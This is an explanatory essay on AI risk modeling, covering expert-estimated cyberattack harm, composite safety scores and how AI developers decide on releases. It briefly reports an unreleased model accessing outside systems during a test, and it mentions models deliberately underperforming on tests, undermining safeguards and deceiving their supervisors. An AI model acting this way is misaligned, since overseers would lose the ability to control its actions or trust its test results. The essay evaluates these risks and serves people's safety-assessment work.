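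The link between benchmarks and crime is weaker for some factors than for others. Breaking into a test system is fairly similar to breaking into a company, but neither benchmark tests negotiation. The researchers linked the chance that a victim pays to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker can lock files. Many human experts found it hard to generalize from the benchmark to the chance of payment.

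AI systems also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The researchers fit a probability curve to each expert's best guess and range, because a single product of the factors would hide how unsure the experts are. A computer draws a random value for each factor from these curves and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of estimates of expected harm.

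All the values in one draw come from the same expert, which matters when experts who expect AI to raise one factor also expect it to raise others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, and another thinks it will change neither. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the original harm. But the first expert expects harm to quadruple and the second expects it to stay the same, so their average is 2.5 times.

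The resulting ranges are very wide. For ransomware against small businesses, the simulated experts' estimates were as follows, in millions of dollars a year.

| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | 9 | 103 | 1,749 |
| A system that solves all the benchmark tasks used | 30 | 196 | 2,910 |

The more capable AI roughly doubles the most likely figure, while the high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The effect of better AI may be less uncertain than that range suggests, because some of the uncertainty, such as whether there are 10 gangs or 40, affects both rows in much the same way and would largely cancel out when comparing them.

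The ranges describe uncertainty about average annual harm, so the high figure also isn't a forecast for a bad year. The harm in any particular year could be higher or lower than every figure in the table.

### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fake emails to the world's best state hackers. The table shows whether AI from October 2025 raised or lowered the estimate of harm. Newer systems have since overtaken that AI.

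| Attackers | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Fake emails that redirect invoice payments | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Password theft, for sale to other criminals | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's online services with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against small businesses | Higher |
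| About ten professionals | Ransomware against large businesses | Lower |
| Highly capable state hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| Highly capable state hackers | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher |
| The most capable state hackers | Spying on a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The fake emails showed the largest increase, because AI can research targets and write personalized messages. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors contributed to the increases, in proportions that varied by scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would draw more police attention.

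In the two scenarios where harm fell, the simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall seems to be an artifact of the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. This can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline number of gangs is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 40, which averages 17. If an estimator keeps 10 as the middle value but narrows the range to 5, 10 or 15, the average falls to 10, and the model will show AI cutting crime by 41%.

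Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. If the estimates were too low by the same factor in every scenario, the order of the risks would still be right, but the estimates would mislead a regulator who sets a limit in dollars. We don't know whether the error is similar across scenarios, because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one.

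### Outcomes missing from the models

The method also leaves out some outcomes and influences, most of which Murray and colleagues list themselves.

Partial success is one of them. The models count an attack as a failure unless every step succeeds. In the ransomware scenario, 10 gangs making 200 attempts each would break in 1,200 times a year but complete only 128 attacks. The other 1,072 break-ins count as harmless, but if each cost the victim $50,000 to investigate and repair, they would add $54 million to the baseline of $102 million. As with oil wells and drugs, the most common failures are worth examining first.

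Extreme losses could matter just as much. An average should include rare disasters, but people struggle to account for them when estimating a typical loss and a plausible range. If one successful attack in a thousand spread beyond its target and cost $1 billion, it would add $1 million to the average damage per success and more than double the expected harm. Murray and colleagues suggest modeling such losses separately, and add that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount.

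The models hold defenses fixed, although companies can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. The researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is a reason to leave defenders out of a first version but not out of a long-range forecast. If nothing else changed, a defense that halved the chance of a break-in would halve the expected harm.

New kinds of attack are harder to include because the method starts from what attackers already do and estimates how AI changes it. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Someone would have to estimate the new number of attacks directly. Experts can't be asked to do this for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

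Many known attacks are missing too. The methodology paper's example lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, and SaferAI modeled nine scenarios. The researchers also defined each scenario narrowly to make it easier to estimate. The nine results therefore don't add up to the total change in cyber risk, which a developer would want to know when deciding on a release.

Finally, in the risk models, attackers are assumed to have full use of the AI's abilities, either because they can get around its safeguards or because they have a version they can modify. The AI's refusal rate therefore doesn't affect the result. Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because attackers without access can go on working as before. If harm is $102 million without AI and would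 be $202 million with it, a safeguard that denies access to three-quarters of attackers reduces the total to $127 million. Applying the factor to the full $202 million would wrongly give $50.5 million.

The estimates leave out partial successes, extreme losses and some kinds of attack, which would raise them, as well as better defenses and safeguards, which would lower them. The published figures are therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on harm.

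### Harm that has no price

All nine models measure harm as annual economic damage in dollars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and even deaths, but they use only dollars for simplicity, which leaves out those other kinds of harm.

A model that measures harm in dollars leaves out some of the harm in these scenarios. In one historical example of data theft, a hacker attacked Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and then blackmailed its patients. The model can count the company's costs but not the patients' distress. The espionage scenario concerns designs for missiles and aircraft, which could be worth more to a rival military than they cost to develop. Sabotage of a power company could cut off electricity to hospitals. During the workshop, some of the human experts raised the possibility of ransomware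 that threatens to harm patients, but the model could account for it only in the estimate of how much ransom a victim would pay.

Someone who ranked the nine attacks by dollars could therefore put a wave of invoice fraud ahead of a blackout that kills people. The method doesn't require measuring harm in dollars, since its first step is to choose the type of harm and the unit. A second model of the same attacks could estimate deaths, and a decision maker could look at both results without first putting a dollar value on a life.

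Murray and colleagues don't claim that the general method covers diffuse risks, such as labor market disruption, where harm builds up through many small effects and there is no sequence of steps to estimate.

### Whether explicit models help

Like other multiplied scores, these models make disagreements easier to find. In the workshop on ransomware, some experts thought AI would bring in few new gangs because the main barrier is getting accepted by the criminal groups that rent out the software. One such group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without these groups by using old ransomware code. Because the number of gangs is a separate factor, the experts can see what evidence would help resolve their disagreement.

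Explicit numbers are also easier to test. According to the methodology paper, a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage needs review if no increase appears, while a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. Numbers also make it possible to set limits in terms of harm. US aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A developer can also estimate what a safeguard achieves by changing the factor it affects and recalculating.

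Aviation has decades of data and a fairly stable set of things that can go wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that AI lacks these advantages. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice. SaferAI staff helped write the paper, so even people who favor AI risk models accept that basic questions about the models' structure, scope and validation are still open.

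Estimators also have to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrower steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but they leave out routes that nobody listed. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate different steps, and then the product of their estimates doesn't describe any attack that could happen.

There is little agreement on standards either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what those are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar lack of scientific agreement across the field. The paper adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions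 and the tools connected to it, and that most organizations don't list possible misuses systematically. The calculation leaves out any scenario that isn't on the list.

A less precise format may suit the evidence better. In a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, also discussed by Jackson and colleagues, assessors place each risk in one of several broad bands for likelihood and severity and record the assumptions behind each placement. This format can't detect a 20% improvement in a safeguard. But when the high estimate for a single scenario is 200 times the low one, the data can't support a limit much finer than a band.

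## Whether composite safety scores mislead release decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, which is a threshold decision. Most evidence on composite safety scores concerns rankings, but it is still useful because it shows how much a score depends on its weights and how well it distinguishes between models.

### How stable the rankings are

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results into nine scores from 0 to 100. Two scores measure how well a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The others cover jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), privacy, fairness, secure code, factual accuracy, and resistance to two kinds of altered wording. A model's overall score is the plain average of all nine.

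The researchers then reranked the 15 highest-scoring models under six sets of weights. One set weights the nine scores equally, and the other five each reflect what matters for a particular use. The healthcare weights, for example, favor factual accuracy, privacy and safety. The table gives the ranks of six models. Some names refer to small versions, with "GPT-5" standing for GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" for Claude Haiku 4.5.

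| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Coding | Customer service | Content moderation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

GPT-4o moved the most, from first place for research to 14th for coding, while GPT-5 never fell below third. Four models came first under at least one set of weights. On average, 27% of model pairs changed order between any two sets of weights.

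Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and ranked all the models under each. The average correlation with the equal-weight ranking was 0.775 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order), so only about 11% of pairs of models changed places. One of the four models that led under equal weights ranked first in 82% of the draws.

This is good evidence that a composite works as a coarse filter. Someone narrowing 121 models to a shortlist can use the overall score without worrying much about the weights. A large drop in the score can also reveal a serious problem. When developers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, its resistance to misleading changes in wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6, and its overall score fell from 72.8 to 50.9.

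The order within the shortlist is much less secure. The top 15 models are within 7 points of one another, and a change in weights can overturn small leads. Eight models came first in at least one of the random draws.

The random weights also test only for mistakes in weighting the included scores. All nine stay in the composite, and any given one gets more than half the weight in only about 0.4% of draws. The stability is therefore another case of the flat maximum, which doesn't protect against leaving out a dimension.

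### A better score with worse privacy

GPT-5's overall score is 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its privacy score is 21.7 points lower. The privacy tests check, among other things, whether a model reproduces email addresses and personal details from documents that may have been in its training data, and whether it refuses to reveal information such as bank details. GPT-5's lower privacy score was offset mainly by its higher jailbreak score, which was 90.2 compared with GPT-4o's 51.4.

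Since "GPT-5" is a small version and GPT-4o is not, the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's newer generation is worse at privacy. Some of the paper's other comparisons between generations also mix models of different sizes. But the arithmetic would be the same for any two models with these results:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 91.1 | 69.4 | −21.7 |
| Average of the other eight scores | 76.4 | 83.4 | +7.0 |
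| Average of all nine | 78.0 | 81.8 | +3.8 |

GPT-5 leads when privacy gets one-ninth of the weight, and its lead would look almost twice as large if privacy were left out. The two models tie when privacy gets about 24% of the weight and the other eight scores share the rest equally, so a hospital that gives privacy more weight than that should prefer GPT-4o. Ranking GPT-5 first isn't necessarily wrong, but the composite misleads readers who take a higher overall score to mean that nothing important got worse.

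The other scores can't replace a missing privacy score, because privacy was almost uncorrelated with most of them. Its correlations with the other eight averaged 0.13 in absolute value. Some dimensions conflict, in that models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests (correlation −0.39). The older Claude-3.5 had the best score for refusing harmful requests (99.3) but scored only 67.2 for answering harmless ones.

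### How reliable a composite is

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it one question at a time, but customers may run the same model inside a scaffold, software that organizes a task and calls the model several times. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety results carry over from one setting to the other.

The study tested six models from early 2026 on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model use simple tools, one had a second copy of the model criticize its answer, and one, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent each to a separate copy and combined the replies. The study scored 60,112 answers in total.

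The first two scaffolds lowered the overall share of safe answers by less than one percentage point, while map-reduce lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Gringras expresses the map-reduce drop as one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, which is also a composite figure. Map-reduce produced one extra wrong answer for every 5 questions on truthfulness alone, but it improved results on the refusal benchmark.

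The average can also hide opposite changes in different models. Across the five models with sycophancy results, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 33.8% when the models answered directly and 34.2% under map-reduce. But on the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, which cut Opus's lead from 38 points to about 2.

Some of these changes may come from the test rather than the model. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In a separate experiment with matched questions, models resisted the user's opinion 53.3% of the time when they answered in their own words and 33.7% of the time when they picked an option. The two formats also had different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure a change in the models' character. But a developer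 could raise or lower a composite score by many points by choosing the format.

Gringras then estimated how well an average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. The measure, called a generalizability coefficient, is

G = M / (M + E)

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and E is the variance due to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. G is 1 if the models would keep their relative scores whichever tests the researcher picked, and 0 if their relative scores depend entirely on that choice.

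The estimate was 0.251. Combined with the study's estimate of M, this means that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests adds an error of about 4.5 points. A model that leads by 3 points on such a composite could easily trail on another set of equally reasonable tests.

But the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers almost everything from useless to very good. The 60,112 answers don't narrow it much, because G depends on differences between models and this calculation included only five. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because its sycophancy answers had mistakenly come from a different model. Other analyses of the data gave estimates of 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58, with similarly wide intervals.

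The study doesn't show whether composite safety scores are reliable. Gringras argues that a developer shouldn't base a release on a figure whose reliability is so uncertain. That is a reasonable rule about who has to provide the evidence, but the result applies only to this mix of four benchmarks. More tests should improve reliability. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, and aiXamine's nine scores draw on 46 tests.

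A developer with a pass mark needs to know how far a composite score could be from the truth. G doesn't measure this, so even a precise value of G wouldn't show whether the composite can support a threshold decision. Suppose every model were truly 90% safe and a test measured each to within a point. G would be zero because the models don't differ, yet the test would correctly show that they all pass a mark of 80.

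The study's stronger evidence against a single score is that changes in how models ranked between benchmarks accounted for more of the variation in the answers (1.9%) than differences in the models' overall safety (1.5%). None of the benchmarks covered help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the study does not show whether results for those risks are equally unstable.

### How developers decide on a release

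None of the three leading developers has published a release rule that adds up different risks. Each sets separate limits by type of risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each type of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is developing it. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, but The Decoder notes that OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

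The response depends on the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives these as the responses to High capability:

| Type of capability | What reaching High triggers |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
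| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

OpenAI couldn't use a composite danger score to choose safeguards. If a model's score rose from 40 to 60, OpenAI wouldn't know whether to filter questions about viruses or protect the model from theft.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

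Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also makes deployment depend on capability thresholds. Gringras notes that the version in force since May 2026 has testers use scaffolds, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for separate risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

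If each risk has its own limit, a model's unusually strong resistance to prompt injection can't offset a tendency to help with bioweapons, as it could in an average. Someone still has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and both judgments involve combining many test results.

### What a single figure can hide

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI cited this evidence and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. According to eWeek, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or reward-based training, while it strengthened the safeguards.

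An average can hide an increase in a single risk. Suppose a developer scores a model on ten equally weighted tests. The honesty score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the other nine scores each rise by 0.05. The average rises by 0.005, so if the developer uses a pass mark for the average, it would release the model.

The three limits in OpenAI's 2025 framework might not catch the problem either, because none of them covers deception. OpenAI listed two related abilities, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, as areas it was still researching. To stop such a release, the company would have to act on a result that had no formal threshold.

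A single risk score also doesn't show why the risk is low. Suppose the probability of a disaster is the product of three probabilities: that a model is capable of causing one, that it would try if it could, and that safeguards would then fail to stop it.

| | Capable | Would try | Safeguards fail | Chance of disaster | If it becomes fully capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
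| Model B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Both models have the same risk today, so a developer who would accept one should accept the other. But a more capable successor to Model A would be five times as dangerous as a successor to Model B. Anyone deciding what to fix before the next release therefore needs the three separate numbers.

### What separate limits leave out

A list of limits, like a composite score, can omit a dimension. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new framework and a similar concern among some members of the European Parliament about a draft EU code that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

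One argument for OpenAI's choice is that a persuasive model isn't necessarily dangerous. Fortune also cites research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. But Google DeepMind does set a limit on harmful manipulation, so the same model could reach Google DeepMind's threshold while OpenAI has no equivalent.

OpenAI's framework sets no limit for privacy either, so a fall of 21.7 points in a privacy score wouldn't trigger any of its three sets of safeguards. That makes sense for rules about severe harm, and companies have other policies on personal data. But a customer or regulator may take "within all the limits" to mean "safe", when the limits cover only a few kinds of risk.

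Separate limits also ignore scores that fall just below them. Suppose a company scores four risks from 0 to 20 and rejects any model that exceeds 10 on any of them, and suppose total harm is the sum of the scores. A model that scores 9 on each risk passes with a total of 36. A model that scores 11 on one risk and 1 on each of the others fails with a total of 14. Rejecting only the second model makes sense if 10 marks the point where a harm becomes unacceptable by itself. If 10 was chosen only for convenience, the company has approved the more harmful model.

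Risks can multiply as well as add. For example, a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it also deceives the people supervising it. OpenAI's table accounts for one such combination, since a High result for cybersecurity probably triggers safeguards against misaligned behavior. But this approach requires someone to think of each combination in advance.

Finally, a company can change its own limits. Fortune reports criticism of a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

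### Profiles

The simplest alternative to a composite is to publish the separate results, as Jin and colleagues did for knowledge, defense and harm. Gringras proposes a scorecard with a row for each benchmark and a column for each way of running the model, and deliberately includes no overall figure. Someone who plans to use a map-reduce scaffold can then look up the results for that scaffold.

Reporting each result separately takes up much more space than reporting one composite score. Four benchmarks and four setups already produce 16 figures for one model, and a serious evaluation would have many more of both. To keep a profile readable, its designers have to group results, and each group is a small composite with its own omissions.

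*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile with eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. The safety dimension includes privacy, toxic language, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. A model could keep the same safety grade if its privacy got worse while its other safety results improved.

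Dividing the results more finely doesn't quickly solve this, because even a score for "resistance to jailbreaks" averages very different results. Deniz and colleagues compared each model's best and worst results across different kinds of jailbreak within the same test and found an average gap of 47 points.

Grading the results loses further detail. Raza and colleagues convert each result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). For most measures where higher is better, any result of 80% or more is excellent, so a system that fails one time in five falls in the same band as one that fails one time in a hundred. For refusing unsafe requests, the default target is between 85% and 95%, so a model that refused 99% would fall outside the top band.

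The framework has a good rule for gaps. If no suitable test exists for a dimension, the evaluator marks it "not applicable" instead of scoring it zero or dropping it, so readers can see that it wasn't measured. This works only for dimensions already on the framework's list.

### Veto rules

A veto rule lets one bad result decide the matter. Raza and colleagues include three:

| Measurement | Cut-off | Consequence |
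|---|---|---|
| Contamination, or how much of a benchmark a model may have seen in training | 0.40 or more | The benchmark's result is void |
| Unsafe-action rate, the share of an AI agent's actions that break a safety rule | 0.20 or more | Safety gets the lowest band, 0, and the system is unsuitable for deployment as tested |
| Confirmation-gating, or how reliably an agent asks before taking a high-impact or irreversible action | Below 0.80 | Oversight gets at most band 1 |

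The first rule protects the evidence and the other two protect users. Unlike an average, none of the three lets speed or fairness make up for an agent breaking safety rules in a quarter of its actions.

It is hard to decide where to set the cut-off. Under the framework's usual bands for rates where lower is better, a system with an unsafe-action rate of 19% would count as "adequate", while one at 20% would be unfit to deploy. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day, that is the difference between breaking 19 safety rules a day and breaking 20. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in practice, and the right cut-off surely depends on the job. Breaking a rule in 1% of actions might be tolerable for an agent that sorts email but not for one that moves money.

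Chance can also decide the result when an agent's true rate is near the cut-off. If the true rate is 18% and a test covers 100 independent actions, the agent has about a one in three chance of reaching 20% and failing. An agent with a true rate of 22% has about a 28% chance of passing, which rises to 62% if its developer can run the test three times and report the best result. A veto rule therefore needs a large enough test and a limit on retries, or the developer should have to show that the whole range of plausible values is below the cut-off.

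Adding more vetoes makes false alarms more common. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests by bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A company that faces frequent false alarms may start granting exceptions, which would weaken the protection the rule provides.

### Weights declared in advance

Some decisions, such as a buyer's choice among 50 models, need an overall score. Raza and colleagues allow one if the evaluator chooses the weights before scoring, records them with the evidence, and justifies them for the intended use. Their framework has no default weights because, they argue, the right ones depend on the setting.

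The aiXamine rankings show why it matters when the weights are chosen. A company selling GPT-4o could wait for the results, adopt the research weights and advertise the best model of the 15. A competitor could adopt the coding weights and rank GPT-4o 14th. Both sets of weights are defensible, so a reader couldn't tell from the formula that someone had chosen it to get the ranking they wanted.

Declaring weights early doesn't remove all of this freedom. A developer usually has a good idea of its model's strengths from earlier tests and can choose weights to suit them. Once the weights are public, developers may also train for the most heavily weighted dimensions and neglect the rest. Weights set in January also can't allow for a problem that nobody expected, such as a new kind of deception discovered in September. The evaluator must then either follow a formula that omits the problem or change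 the formula after seeing the results. Changing the formula is usually better, if the evaluator publishes both versions and explains the change.

### A score in the form of a tree

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed a measure, called CoRIx, that keeps the summary and the details together. NIST's slides describe the score as an entire tree, in which each level gives more detail than the one above. The bottom level contains individual answers from people who used a system and from annotators who reviewed the conversations. Each higher point summarizes the ones below it, perhaps with an average, a chart or a paragraph of text.

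One worked example covers fairness and bias. In field tests with ordinary users, the users' answers average 0.375 and the annotators' 0.533, for a combined score of 0.454. Red teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, gives 0.838. The next level up takes the maximum of the field-test and red-team scores, so the fairness risk score is 0.838. Averaging them would have given 0.646 and made the red-team result look less serious.

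Readers who doubt the 0.838 can follow the branch down to the answers that produced it, and those who think red teaming is too artificial can use the 0.454 instead. This handles the problem of composites inside profiles better than a flat list does, because readers decide how far to break down each composite.

The tree still needs a rule for combining results at every branch, and a designer can choose averages in some places and maximums in others. If two evaluators build different trees, their top-level figures aren't comparable. Busy readers may also look only at the top-level figure, which is itself a composite. Like an average, the tree leaves out any dimension its designer didn't include.

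### Whether a profile just moves the weighing elsewhere

Someone has to weigh the results before a model is released. Critics can fairly object that a profile only moves this weighing from a published formula to the reader's private judgment, which nobody can check. Some evidence supports them. Simple formulas beat human judges in the studies Dawes collected, and people gave too much weight to proxies in the experiments by Fischer and colleagues. An official with 16 figures and no formula may be swayed by whichever result is most alarming.

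A profile of separate scores often makes weighing the dimensions easier or unnecessary. If one model is at least as good as another on every dimension, readers can rank them without weights. If the results conflict, readers can work out which weights would change the choice. A hospital choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, only has to decide whether privacy deserves more than about a quarter of the total weight. A hospital that has only the overall scores of 78.0 and 81.8 can't use this method, because it can't recover the separate scores from them. Readers who have the profile can still calculate a composite.

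Readers also have different priorities. GPT-4o ranked third under the healthcare weights and 14th under the coding weights, so a single published ranking would serve either hospitals or software firms badly. This argument is weaker for a release decision, because the developer makes one choice that affects everyone. The critics have a point there, and the remedy is for the developer to make its weighing public. It can announce its vetoes and weights before testing, publish the full profile beside the resulting score, and explain in writing any decision that departs from those vetoes and weights. The adding up, which people do badly, is then done by formula, and outsiders can check the judgments that went into it.
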